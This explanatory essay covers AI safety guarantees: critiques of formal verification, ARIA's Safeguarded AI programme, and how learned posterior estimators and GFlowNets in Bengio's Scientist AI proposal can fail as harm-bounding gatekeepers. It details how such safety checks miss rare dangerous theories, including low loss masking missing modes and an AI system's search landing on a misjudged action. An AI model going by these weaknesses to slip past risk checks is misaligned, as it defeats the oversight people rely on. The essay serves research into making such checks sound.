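A tank with eleven pressure levels is easy to describe, but critics doubt that anyone can describe the settings in which advanced AI would be most dangerous. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and can at best cover rough approximations of the physical world over short periods. Formal verification ruled out certain bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but it guaranteed nothing about the landing. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

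Dickson's main example is DNA. To prove that a new virus is harmless, someone would need a model of how it affects the human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, objects more generally that someone still has to show that a world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

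Proponents reply that they can start with narrower claims. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain known pathogens, which requires a list of forbidden sequences but no model of the human body. A commenter on Dickson's essay accused Dickson of ignoring this. But in the same paper, Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an AI system that could verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Dickson's objection does apply to that proposal. Dalrymple's criteria for the ARIA programme's first applications were stricter, requiring a domain that scientists already understand in principle and whose behaviour isn't too sensitive to its starting conditions.

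For people and other things that nobody can predict well, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest cautious world models that include a set of possible behaviours. The proof must hold for all of them, as the weaker certificate does for every probability up to 0.3. This avoids having to predict what a person will do, but someone must still check that the set is large enough.

They also argue that an AI system can't be very dangerous unless it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if it can, accurate world models must be possible. I find this unconvincing, because an AI system has to predict the results of just one plan to cause harm, whereas a safety proof needs a model that covers every plan the system might try.

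Their best reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least has them written down. A regulator who reads the tank's model can find the number 1/4 and ask the company where it came from, and so can outside experts if the company publishes the model. The number may still be wrong, but critics have a specific assumption to test.

### Where the ARIA programme stands

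Safeguarded AI has since moved away from the physical systems that would have tested these arguments. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that the agency had cancelled its planned machine-learning project because AI models were improving faster than expected. Dalrymple expected commercial developers to produce many of the necessary capabilities soon. According to Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, ARIA moved the project's £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also wrote that an international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely.

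ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a total budget of £59 million for the programme, which ends in late 2027. The agency dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. These test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to areas such as energy and medical devices. He expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions that people have to read.

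ARIA gives the pace of AI progress as its reason for the change, but cybersecurity also suits the method better than medicine or politics, because a program's surroundings consist largely of other programs. There is a good precedent in an earlier American military research programme, where formally verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. World models can still omit something important, however. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the hardware, which the proofs had assumed to be reliable.

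## How a trained network comes to output a posterior probability

The certificate for the tank's pressure relied on one world model or a fixed range of them. When nobody knows which model is right, a safety claim can use a posterior probability instead. Nobody can fill in a table like the relief valve's for realistic problems, so researchers train neural networks to estimate the entries.

### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

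Suppose a plant has 100 valves, each either sound or sticky. Each theory specifies which valves are sticky, so there are $2^{100}$ theories, more than $10^{30}$. If every test concerned just one valve, the calculation would split into 100 small ones. But a pressure reading may depend on many valves together, and then Bayes' rule can require a sum over all the combinations.

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Yoshua Bengio lets a theory be any computer program and makes the prior proportional to $2^{-L}$ for a program of $L$ bits, which favours short explanations. There are more than $10^{90}$ possible programs of 300 bits. Nobody can add up the products of prior and likelihood (the probability of the data under the theory) for all of them, even if each product is easy to compute.

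An older method, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), avoids this sum by moving at random from theory to theory so that it eventually visits each in proportion to its posterior. It only compares the products for two theories at a time. However, it must be rerun for each new dataset, and it can take a long time to get from one plausible theory to a very different one.

### Learning from simulated cases

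Amortized inference does most of the work once, in advance. Its most direct form is *neural posterior estimation*:

1. Draw a theory at random from the prior.
2. Simulate data under that theory.
3. Feed the network the data but not the theory, and adjust its weights so that it gives more probability to the theory that generated the data.
4. Repeat this many times.
5. To use the network, feed in real data and run it once, which is called a *forward pass*.

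Of 10,000 simulated valves, about 9,000 would be sound, and 900 of those would open late. About 1,000 would be sticky, and 600 of those would open late. Sticky valves would then account for 40 per cent of the 1,500 late openings, which is the posterior that Bayes' rule gave. The network can therefore learn this posterior from frequencies, without adding up products over theories.

The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct theory. If the network outputs $q$ for "sticky" after a late opening, its average loss on those cases is $-0.4 \ln q - 0.6 \ln(1-q)$. An output of 0.1 gives 0.98 and an output of 0.5 gives 0.69. The minimum is 0.67, at $q = 0.4$. In general, for a theory $T$ and data $D$,

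$$E[-\ln q(T \mid D)] = E[H(P(\cdot \mid D))] + E[\mathrm{KL}(P(\cdot \mid D)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid D))]$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the true posterior, the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data, and no network can reduce it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from the posterior. It is never negative and is zero only if the two are identical, so the loss is lowest exactly when $q$ is the true posterior.

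*Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (Huang, Lee and He, 2026) uses this method to decide how much a small clinical study should rely on data from earlier patients. Its network takes about 8 milliseconds per dataset, roughly a thousandth of the time MCMC needs.

A trained network outputs the exact posterior only under three idealizations. First, the network must be able to represent the true posterior. The network that Huang and colleagues use can only output a bell curve, so it couldn't represent a posterior with two peaks. Second, there must be unlimited simulated data. With only 15 late openings, the share of sticky valves could easily come out at 30 or 50 per cent. Third, training must find the lowest possible loss, which the usual methods don't guarantee for neural networks.

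Even a perfectly trained network outputs the posterior implied by the simulator, which may leave out the corroded pipe. If the simulator never produces a certain kind of data, the loss does not constrain the network's output for that data. Huang and colleagues therefore describe their approximation as valid only over the range their simulator covers.

### Variational objectives and GFlowNets

Other methods start from the real data and need only the product of prior and likelihood for whichever theory they are considering. *Variational inference* looks for the distribution $q$ that minimizes

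$$E_q[\ln q(T) - \ln P(D \mid T)P(T)] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid D)) - \ln P(D)$$

A program can estimate the left-hand side by drawing theories from $q$. The right-hand side contains $P(D)$, the sum that nobody can calculate, but $P(D)$ doesn't depend on $q$, so the loss is still smallest when $q$ is the true posterior. The loss is then $-\ln P(D)$, which for the late opening is $-\ln 0.15$, or about 1.90.

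A *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, builds a theory in steps, for instance by adding one fault at a time. The aim is to produce each finished theory $T$ with probability proportional to a score $R(T)$, here the product of prior and likelihood. *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks* (2024) explains that this aim can't serve directly as a loss because it involves an unknown total score and an intractable sum over all routes to a theory.

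Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, replaced it with a condition on one route at a time:

$$Z \prod_t P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1}) = R(T) \prod_t P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the partly built theory after $t$ steps, $P_F$ is the probability the network gives each step, and $Z$ is a single number the network also learns. A theory with two faults can be built by adding them in either order, so the backward probabilities $P_B$ are needed to divide its score between the two routes. The loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the two sides, so it is zero when they are equal.

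If the condition holds on every route, summing it over the routes that lead to $T$ gives $Z\,q(T) = R(T)$, because the backward probabilities of those routes sum to 1. For the valve, $Z\,q(\text{sound}) = 0.09$ and $Z\,q(\text{sticky}) = 0.06$. The two probabilities must also sum to 1, so the network has learned a $Z$ of 0.15, which is the denominator of Bayes' rule, and posterior probabilities of 0.6 for sound and 0.4 for sticky.

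Two older GFlowNet losses, flow matching and detailed balance, impose similar conditions on single states or steps, and they also reach zero at a correct solution. The methods are closely related. Whitammer and colleagues prove that training with trajectory balance on the network's own samples is equivalent to minimizing a certain KL divergence. For someone reading the loss, though, they differ in an important way:

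| Method | Loss at the exact posterior | Value for the late opening | Known in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural posterior estimation | The uncertainty that remains | 0.67 | No |
| Variational inference | $-\ln P(D)$ | 1.90 | No |
| Trajectory balance | Zero | 0 | Yes |

### The Predictor and the Explainer

The central component of Scientist AI is a network called the *Predictor*. It takes a query with a context $x$ and a statement $y$, and returns $Q(y \mid x)$, an estimate of the posterior probability that $y$ is true. The statements are in ordinary language, mathematics or code. The training data separate facts from claims, so "the operator wrote that the valve is sound" counts as evidence about the valve, not as a fact about it.

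The Predictor can output a probability directly, or it can average over explanatory statements generated by a second trained model, the *Explainer*. Suppose the query is whether using the valve will cause a spill, given that it opened late in a test. The Explainer generates the statement "the valve is sticky". The Predictor gives this a probability of 0.4, and it gives a spill a probability of 0.2 if the statement is true and 0.001 if it is false. The weighted average is 0.0806, as before. With many statements, the system samples combinations of truth values instead of going through every combination.

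The Explainer only chooses which statements to consider, and the Predictor produces every probability. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to make computation more efficient, not as an independent source of truth.

If the direct answer were 3 per cent and the average 8 per cent, at least one of the Predictor's outputs must be wrong. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) made this comparison for seven leading language models that had no such training. The two answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro was almost perfectly consistent on most questions but persistently inconsistent on a few. In every model, larger disagreements tended to go with larger errors. Agreement does not prove that the outputs are right, because a network that had learned the valve's two late-opening chances the wrong way round could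 return 0.46 per cent by both methods.

Bengio and colleagues require a training objective $J$ that is never negative and is zero only if the Predictor matches the exact posterior on every query. They don't give a formula for $J$, which a future design must supply. Trajectory balance shows that such an objective is possible when a program can calculate a theory's prior and likelihood. Calculating these is much harder when the theory is an English sentence and the dataset is drawn from human writing. They want $J$ to penalize inconsistent probabilities, but consistency alone isn't enough, since a network could be consistent and still have the wrong prior. They also accept that in practice the Predictor will never represent a fully consistent distribution, so $J$ would stay above zero.

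### What the regulator receives

The company can send the regulator the network's weights and the figure of 8 per cent. The regulator can then check every multiplication and addition in the forward pass, but this only confirms that the network outputs 8 per cent for that query. In a formal proof, each step follows a rule that can't lead from true statements to a false one. The steps of a forward pass carry no comparable guarantee that the result agrees with Bayes' rule. The prior and the data shaped the weights during training, but the forward pass doesn't refer back to them.

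The company might add its training loss as evidence. Bengio suggested using training errors to put confidence intervals around a network's probabilities, but in neural posterior estimation those errors can't be determined from the total loss. Averaged over late and prompt openings, a perfect network for the valve has a loss of 0.262, while one that ignores the test and always outputs the prior has a loss of 0.325. A reported loss of 0.27 is close to perfect, but the regulator can only know this by calculating 0.262 from the true posterior. With a more informative test, the minimum would be lower and 0.27 could be a poor result. The regulator can still use the loss to judge which of two networks is better on average, provided both are evaluated on the same cases.

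### When the minimum is zero

A loss with a known minimum of zero seems to solve this problem. In the three-theory version of the valve example, the products of prior and likelihood were 0.088 for a sound valve, 0.06 for a sticky one and 0.02 for a corroded pipe. Suppose a GFlowNet has learned the correct ratio between the probabilities of the first two but gives the corroded pipe a probability of one in a million. Its $Z$ is 0.148.

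The balance condition holds almost perfectly for the first two theories, but for the third, the corroded pipe, the squared log ratio is about 140. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (2026) notes that GFlowNet training usually draws its samples from a distribution that depends on the network itself. If the samples come directly from this network, the corroded pipe appears once in a million draws and the average loss is 0.00014. In 10,000 draws, there is a 99 per cent chance that it never appears and the measured loss is almost zero. Yet the network assigns a spill a probability of 8 per cent, while the correct figure for these three theories is 19 per cent.

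Bengio calls this a missing mode, considers it the most serious kind of error for safety, and notes that sampling from the network doesn't reveal it. The proposed remedy is to draw some theories from a more exploratory source, including theories in the scientific literature. This helps only with theories that the source produces. The exact guarantee for trajectory balance requires zero loss on every complete route. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) states that a small loss, or zero loss on a sample of routes, is not enough.

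Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, work out what a small loss does imply. Let $p$ be the true posterior, $q$ the network's distribution and $\ell$ the average squared log ratio. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \leq c\,\sqrt{K\ell}$$

For trajectory balance, $c$ is at most 2. The coverage factor $K$ is the largest ratio, across all routes, of a route's share of the disagreement between the network and the truth to its share of the training samples. In the example, the corroded pipe accounts for half the disagreement and a millionth of the samples, so $K$ is 500,000. The right-hand side is about 2.0, and the actual divergence is 1.4. With a $K$ of 1, the same loss would have guaranteed a divergence below 0.003. But calculating $K$ required the true posterior, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this is infeasible in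 practice. If the training samples missed the disagreement completely, $K$ is infinite and the bound places no limit on the divergence.

Some networks can't reach zero loss. In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) studied a common type of network for graphs that can't distinguish certain pairs of steps. When the correct probabilities were 0.1 and 0.9, it could only output 0.5 for each. They also examined two GFlowNet variants that can have zero loss and still be wrong if the programmer doesn't set the flow into each finished object equal to its score. These faulty versions scored 100 per cent on a popular accuracy measure in every task where they ran, while a standard GFlowNet that learned the target much better scored between 81 and 97 per cent. A regulator told that a loss is near zero therefore has to check which loss it is and what the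 developers left out of it.

An average error also doesn't show how accurate any single answer is. Suppose $J$, the average squared error over a million equally weighted queries, is one millionth. Every answer might be off by 0.001, or one answer might be off by 1 and the rest exact.

The accuracy result of Bengio and colleagues has this limit too. It concerns queries on which the Predictor is confident but the exact posterior is not, for example when the Predictor puts the probability of harm below 1 per cent and the posterior puts it above 2 per cent. If the Predictor converges to the posterior on the queries it will face, the share of such cases shrinks towards zero as training continues. Some may remain after any finite amount of training, and the result doesn't identify them, so the regulator can't tell whether the question about the relief valve is one of them.

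## Errors of learned posteriors

When a network estimates that the relief valve has an 8 per cent chance of causing a spill, the error in this estimate can come from the network's design, its training or the query. Researchers measure these errors separately because fixing one often doesn't reduce another. They use problems where they can calculate the true posterior or estimate it closely.

### Splitting the error into parts

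Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, introduced the usual way to divide the error. For one query, let $p$ be the true posterior, $q$ the network's output, and $q^*$ the closest distribution to $p$ that the network's output format allows. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}_{\text{inference gap}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - \mathrm{KL}(q^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{amortization gap}}$$

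The approximation gap is the error that remains even with the best possible output for a given query. The amortization gap is the extra error from using a single network to produce the outputs for all queries.

The pressure in a tank is a simple example where the exact posterior can be calculated. The pressure is expressed as a difference from its normal level, in units that make the prior a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Each gauge reading is the true pressure plus an independent error that follows the same bell curve. After $n$ readings with average $\bar y$, the exact posterior is a bell curve with mean $n\bar y/(n+1)$ and variance $1/(n+1)$. Three readings that average 2 give a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If pressures above 2 are dangerous, the probability that the tank is at a dangerous pressure is about 16 per cent.

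Now take a deliberately crude network. It receives only the average reading, multiplies it by a learned number $w$, and outputs a bell curve centred on the result, always with variance 0.5. Half of its training simulations have one reading and half have three. For an output with mean $m$ and variance $v$, and a true posterior with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \tfrac12\left(\frac{v}{s^2} - 1 - \ln\frac{v}{s^2}\right) + \frac{(m-\mu)^2}{2s^2}$$

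Each row of the table adds a cause of error to those above it. The gaps are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Cause of error | Output mean | Output variance | Inference gap | Estimated chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact posterior) | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 16% |
| The variance is fixed at 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.153 | 24% |
| One multiplier serves all queries ($w = 0.6$) | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 13% |
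| Training used only 100 simulations ($w = 0.55$) | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.473 | 10% |
| Training stopped early ($w = 0.5$) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.653 | 8% |

The approximation gap is 0.153 nats. The other 0.5 nats are the amortization gap, which has three causes here. First, the same multiplier is used for one reading, where the ideal is 0.5, and for three readings, where it is 0.75, so perfect training produces a compromise of 0.6. Second, with 100 simulations, the best-fitting multiplier typically differs from 0.6 by about 0.05. Third, an optimizer that starts at zero and stops too soon may only reach 0.5.

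The divergence rises at every step, but the estimated danger rises at first and then falls to half the correct value. A regulator who knew only that the divergence was 0.653 nats couldn't tell whether the estimate was too high or too low.

The network's error can be much larger on a query unlike the training data. Suppose the plant takes 24 readings and they again average 2. The exact posterior has mean 1.92 and variance 0.04, so the chance of danger is 34 per cent. The network receives the same average as before, so it again returns 8 per cent. The gap is now about 15 nats, and the training loss does not reflect it because no simulation had 24 readings.

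### Measured gaps

Cremer and colleagues measured the gaps in variational autoencoders, which are pairs of networks trained together on images. In these experiments, the decoder generates an image from 50 hidden numbers. The encoder takes an image and outputs an approximate posterior for those numbers, here a separate bell curve for each number. To find $q^*$, they discarded the encoder's output and optimized the bell curves for one image at a time.

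| Images | Approximation gap (nats) | Amortization gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified colour photographs (CIFAR) | 14.75 | 37.47 |

The total for the photographs is 52 nats, or about one nat per hidden number, somewhat more than in the tank example. A more flexible output format reduced the approximation gap for the photographs to 1.60 nats, but the amortization gap was then 42.12 nats, so on harder data most of the error came from sharing one network across inputs.

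These figures may understate the approximation gap for systems that don't adapt to their estimator, such as a chemical plant. Cremer and colleagues found that the decoder, which defines the true posterior, learns posteriors that suit the encoder's format.

A larger encoder cut the amortization gap for images of clothing from 4.22 to 3.09. But this was measured on training images, and encoders also overfit, so their estimates are less accurate on new images. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Amortized Inference Regularization*, therefore restricted the encoder, for example by adding noise to its inputs during training. One version reduced the inference gap on new images of digits from 8.54 to 6.34 nats, but slightly raised it on a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets.

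### Errors that more data won't remove

The crude network for the tank would do better if it also received the number of readings. Young (2026) analyses a more realistic case of the same problem in *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes*. A Gaussian process is a probability model for an unknown curve. A program can calculate its exact posterior from measurements at known positions, but this becomes slow with many measurements. A neural process is a faster alternative, a network that turns each measurement into a list of features, averages the lists and outputs a prediction with a variance.

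Averaging features discards information. In Young's smallest example, measurements at positions 0.10 and 0.90 have the same average feature as measurements at 0.45 and 0.55. The correct posterior variance is 0.30 for the first pair and 0.94 for the second, but the network has to give the same output for both. Averaging the products of features as well fixes this. With 500 measurements, it reduced the amortization gap from 0.0014 to 0.000028 nats.

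Another error remains after that change. In a Gaussian process, the uncertainty depends on the positions of the measurements, not their values. A neural process mixes positions and values in its features, so the values also affect its stated uncertainty. Young kept the positions fixed, drew new values many times and recorded how much the network's variance changed. Part of this variation stayed at about 0.21 whether there were 5 measurements or 1,000. Young proves that the error can persist however much data there is, and calls it irreducible for networks of this design. A network that calculated its variance from positions alone would avoid the error, but it could do worse where the values help identify the kind of problem.

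Limited training can cause a similar failure even when the architecture is adequate. Many estimators have one network that summarizes the data and another that turns the summary into a posterior. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that if part of the summary contains no information about some unknown quantity, the second network learns to ignore that part. The summary network then gets almost no training signal to improve it, and the output for that quantity stays at the prior. In two of the paper's three test problems with known answers, the failure persisted even with 100,000 simulations.

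Adding a second loss that trains the summary to predict the average value of each unknown closed the gap in all three test problems and helped in three of four realistic ones. In the fourth, which concerned the gut bacteria of wild mice, one type of summary network improved only slightly and the others not at all.

An estimator stuck in this way would not account for the relief valve's late opening. It would give a 2 per cent chance of a spill, the figure from the priors, when the correct answer is 8 per cent.

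### Overconfident posteriors

*A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest test of whether such errors matter in practice. It covers neural posterior estimation and related methods that need only a simulator. A 95 per cent credible region is a set of values to which the posterior gives 95 per cent of the probability. Over many simulated cases, such regions should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. If they contain it less often, the estimator is overconfident.

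They used seven problems, ranging from an invented exercise to estimating the masses of two colliding black holes from gravitational waves. Training budgets ran from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. For each budget, they trained five networks per amortized method and tested them on at least 5,000 new cases. The other methods start afresh for each observation, so the researchers repeated the whole procedure for 300 observations.

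Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Small budgets made this more common, but large ones didn't always prevent it. The methods that start afresh tended to do worse than the amortized ones, even though they concentrate on a single observation. They were also much harder to test, because evaluating one of them on the common problems took about 2,800 days of processor time, compared with 200 for an amortized method.

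Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently raised the share of regions that contained the truth, compared with the average single network. Such an ensemble requires five times as much training, and some ensembles were still overconfident. The benefit was less reliable when each network trained on a different random resample of the simulations, possibly because each network then saw fewer distinct examples.

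*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) describes two later remedies. *Balancing* adds a term to the training loss that favours wider posteriors, and the resulting estimators were often close to calibrated or underconfident. Bayesian neural networks, which average over many plausible settings of the weights, also reduced overconfidence and can work with few simulations.

Delaunoy prefers posteriors that are too wide to ones that are too narrow because, in science, wrongly excluding the true value can mislead researchers, while a region that is too large only delays them. This argument doesn't carry over directly to harm, because widening a posterior can either raise or lower the estimated chance of danger. In the tank example, the fixed variance was too wide and raised the estimate from 16 to 24 per cent. But if the exact posterior had mean 2.5 and variance 0.25, the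 true chance of danger would be 84 per cent, and widening the variance to 0.5 would lower the estimate to 76 per cent. Olischläger and colleagues add that an estimator that ignores the data and always returns the prior satisfies the balancing condition perfectly, so the valve estimator that always reports 2 per cent would pass.

### Data the simulator can't produce

Hermans and colleagues assumed that the simulator was correct. In *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, Kelly, Frazier and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when it isn't. They divide the amortization gap at the real observation into an estimation error, which depends on how much training data lies nearby, and an extrapolation error, which arises when the simulator could not have produced data like the observation. They prove an upper bound on the estimation error that shrinks as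 training concentrates near the observation, but they do not bound the extrapolation error.

In one experiment, the simulator could produce only positive numbers, but 5 per cent of the real data came from a source centred on −1, much as a faulty gauge might occasionally return a negative pressure. In 100 repetitions with 20,000 simulations each, the 95 per cent intervals from standard neural posterior estimation never contained the target value, the parameter that best matched the mean and variance of the data.

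Their remedy gives more weight to simulations that resemble the observation and allows that some features of the data may be wrong.

| Method | Share of 95% intervals containing the target |
|---|---|
| Standard neural posterior estimation | 0% |
| Weighted training only | 17% or 19%, depending on the weighting |
| Allowance for wrong features only | 30% |
| Both | 98% or 85%, depending on the weighting |

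Because the weighting depends only on the data, not on the unknown parameter, it doesn't change the posterior that the network is trained to learn. But it ties the network to one observation, which removes much of the speed of amortized inference. The allowance for wrong features also depends on an assumption about what kinds of mismatch are likely, which an outside party would need to examine like any other part of the model.

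### Where GFlowNets go wrong

A GFlowNet that has missed the corroded pipe can show almost no loss, as in the earlier example. Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees*, prove that a nearly correct distribution can also have an arbitrarily large loss. Suppose a theory's true probability is one in a million and the network gives it one in a trillion. No event's probability changes by more than about a millionth, but the squared log ratio for that theory is 191, so the loss will spike if training samples it. Lei and colleagues also prove that limiting the loss can limit the error in the distribution. These guarantees require the loss limit to hold on every route, and with $2^{100}$ combinations of faulty valves nobody can check them all.

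Training can also stop too soon without any visible sign. An optimizer changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, and stops when no small change helps. Hu and colleagues show that some imbalance may remain at that point which the network's weights can't correct to first order. This imbalance doesn't affect the gradient, so further training doesn't remove it. A table with a separate entry for every step would leave no such imbalance, but it would be far too large for realistic problems. Under their assumptions, including good coverage by the training samples, the divergence from the target shrinks towards a limit set by the imbalance. The part above that limit falls as the inverse square root of the number of training steps, so a hundred times more training cuts it to a tenth but leaves the limit unchanged.

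Da Silva and colleagues proved that the damage from a faulty step depends on how much of the total probability flows through it. If the first step of a GFlowNet determines whether the pipe is corroded, an error there affects every combination of faults it then builds, whereas an equal error in a rarely used final step affects very little.

More exploration is the natural way to find missing theories, but random exploration can waste samples. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) gives the example of a GFlowNet learning a distribution made of rings. If the GFlowNet explores by taking occasional random steps, it may keep sampling a region it has already learned well while misrepresenting other likely regions.

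### Correcting one answer at a time

Optimizing the approximation separately for each query can reduce an amortization gap that comes from sharing one network. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes doing this with the network's output as the starting point. In the tank example, this would move the mean from 1.0 to 1.5 and raise the estimated danger from 8 to 24 per cent. It would remove the whole amortization gap but leave the approximation gap of 0.153.

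The calculation can take a lot of computing, which is why Cremer and colleagues optimized only 1,000 images of digits or clothing and 100 photographs. It also needs the prior and likelihood for each candidate, and sometimes their gradients, whereas the original training may have needed only a simulator. In *ASPIRE*, Orozco, Siahkoohi and colleagues (2024) move most of the computation to the training stage. Their method uses the network's current answers and the physics of the problem to calculate better summaries of the data, trains again on these and repeats. They applied it to ultrasound images of the brain taken through the skull, where doctors can't wait for a long calculation.

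Refinement also makes a regulator's checks harder. An amortized network is fixed, so anyone can test it on thousands of simulated cases. Once the company optimizes each answer separately, the regulator has to test the whole procedure, and repeating it thousands of times may take too much computation.

*Importance reweighting* corrects the probabilities without changing the network. Draw theories from the network and give each draw the weight

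$$\frac{P(D \mid T)\,P(T)}{q(T)}$$

Suppose the network gives "sticky" a probability of 0.1 after the late opening, when the correct figure is 0.4. Of 1,000 draws, about 900 are "sound", each with weight 0.09/0.9 = 0.1, and 100 are "sticky", each with weight 0.06/0.1 = 0.6. The weights total 90 for "sound" and 60 for "sticky", and dividing each by their sum gives the correct probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

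Reweighting works here because both theories appear among the draws. It fails for the earlier GFlowNet that gave the corroded pipe one chance in a million. A draw of the corroded pipe would get a weight of 20,000 and correct the answer, but 1,000 draws will almost certainly not include one. Every draw of a sound or sticky valve gets the same weight, 0.148. People often judge reweighting by how much the weights vary, so the result looks perfect even though the spill estimate is still 8 per cent instead of 19. Cremer and colleagues warn that this check can fail when the draws miss an important part of the posterior.

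### One bad answer among thousands

Most of the evidence above consists of averages, but a regulator has to decide about a single action. The crude network with $w = 0.5$ happens to be exactly right for queries with one reading, since the true posterior then has mean $\bar y/2$ and variance 0.5. If 9,999 of every 10,000 queries were of this kind and the other was the query with 24 readings, the network would be wrong only on that one, where it reports 8 per cent and the correct figure is 34 per cent.

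Better training wouldn't help, because the best multiplier for this mixture is still almost exactly 0.5. Testing the average loss wouldn't reveal the problem either. The exception raises the average by about 0.00017, while chance alone moves an average over 10,000 test cases by about 0.007. The average also weights each query by how often it occurs, regardless of the consequences of a wrong answer. In a plant, the conditions that lead to a disaster are usually rare, so a simulator that samples from the prior produces few examples of them.

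Queries that are rare in testing may also be common in use. Suppose an estimator is accurate except for one action in 10,000, which it wrongly rates as almost free of risk. A company that asks about one random action will almost never meet the error. But if its AI system considers 1,000 random actions and picks the one with the lowest estimated risk, the list has about a 9.5 per cent chance of including a misjudged action, which the system will then choose.

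## From a posterior to a bound on harm

A harm bound that covers every action at once holds even when an AI system searches for the action with the lowest estimated risk. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves such a bound for a system that can calculate exact posteriors. The result doesn't require independent data, so each observation may depend on earlier ones and on the system's own actions.

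### The most dangerous plausible theory

The paper explains the idea with a committee of wise people, each with a theory that fits the data equally well. One of the theories is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its predictions of harm, the average may be lower than the correct theory's prediction. If it acts on the highest prediction, the true probability of harm can't exceed that prediction. Real theories differ in plausibility, so the method takes the highest prediction only among theories with enough posterior probability.

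Given a cutoff $\alpha$, a theory is kept if its posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of itself and every more probable theory. This combined posterior never exceeds 1, so every theory with a posterior of at least $\alpha$ is kept.

In the three-theory version of the valve example, the probability of a spill is 0.001 if the valve is sound, 0.2 if it is sticky and 1 if the pipe is corroded. With $\alpha$ = 0.0009, the bound changes as follows:

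| Test results so far | Sound | Sticky | Corroded | Average risk | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 4.1% | 100% |
| One late opening | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 19% | 100% |
| Then one prompt opening | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0 | 4.7% | 20% |
| Then eight more prompt openings | 0.9995 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.11% | 0.1% |

A corroded pipe always makes the valve open late, so one on-time opening rules it out. The sticky-valve hypothesis drops below the cutoff only at the ninth on-time opening. The bound is then slightly lower than the average because it excludes that hypothesis.

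To state the theorem (Proposition 4.5), let $T^*$ be the true theory, $P(T^*)$ its prior, $x$ the proposed action and its circumstances, and $\delta$ the probability of failure that the regulator will tolerate. If $P(T^*)$ is above zero and $\alpha < \delta\,P(T^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, T^*, D) \;\leq\; \max_{T \text{ above the cutoff}} P(\text{harm} \mid x, T, D)$$

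at every time and for every $x$. If the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and $\delta$ is 0.05, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0005. The regulator doesn't know which valve theory is true, so it has to use the smallest prior on the list, 0.02, which puts $\alpha$ below 0.001.

The guarantee can fail only if a misleading run of data pushes the true theory below the cutoff. For example, a sticky valve has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of opening promptly nine times in a row. The action the AI system proposes doesn't affect whether such a run has occurred, so searching through a million actions doesn't make failure more likely.

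### Why the true theory rarely drops out

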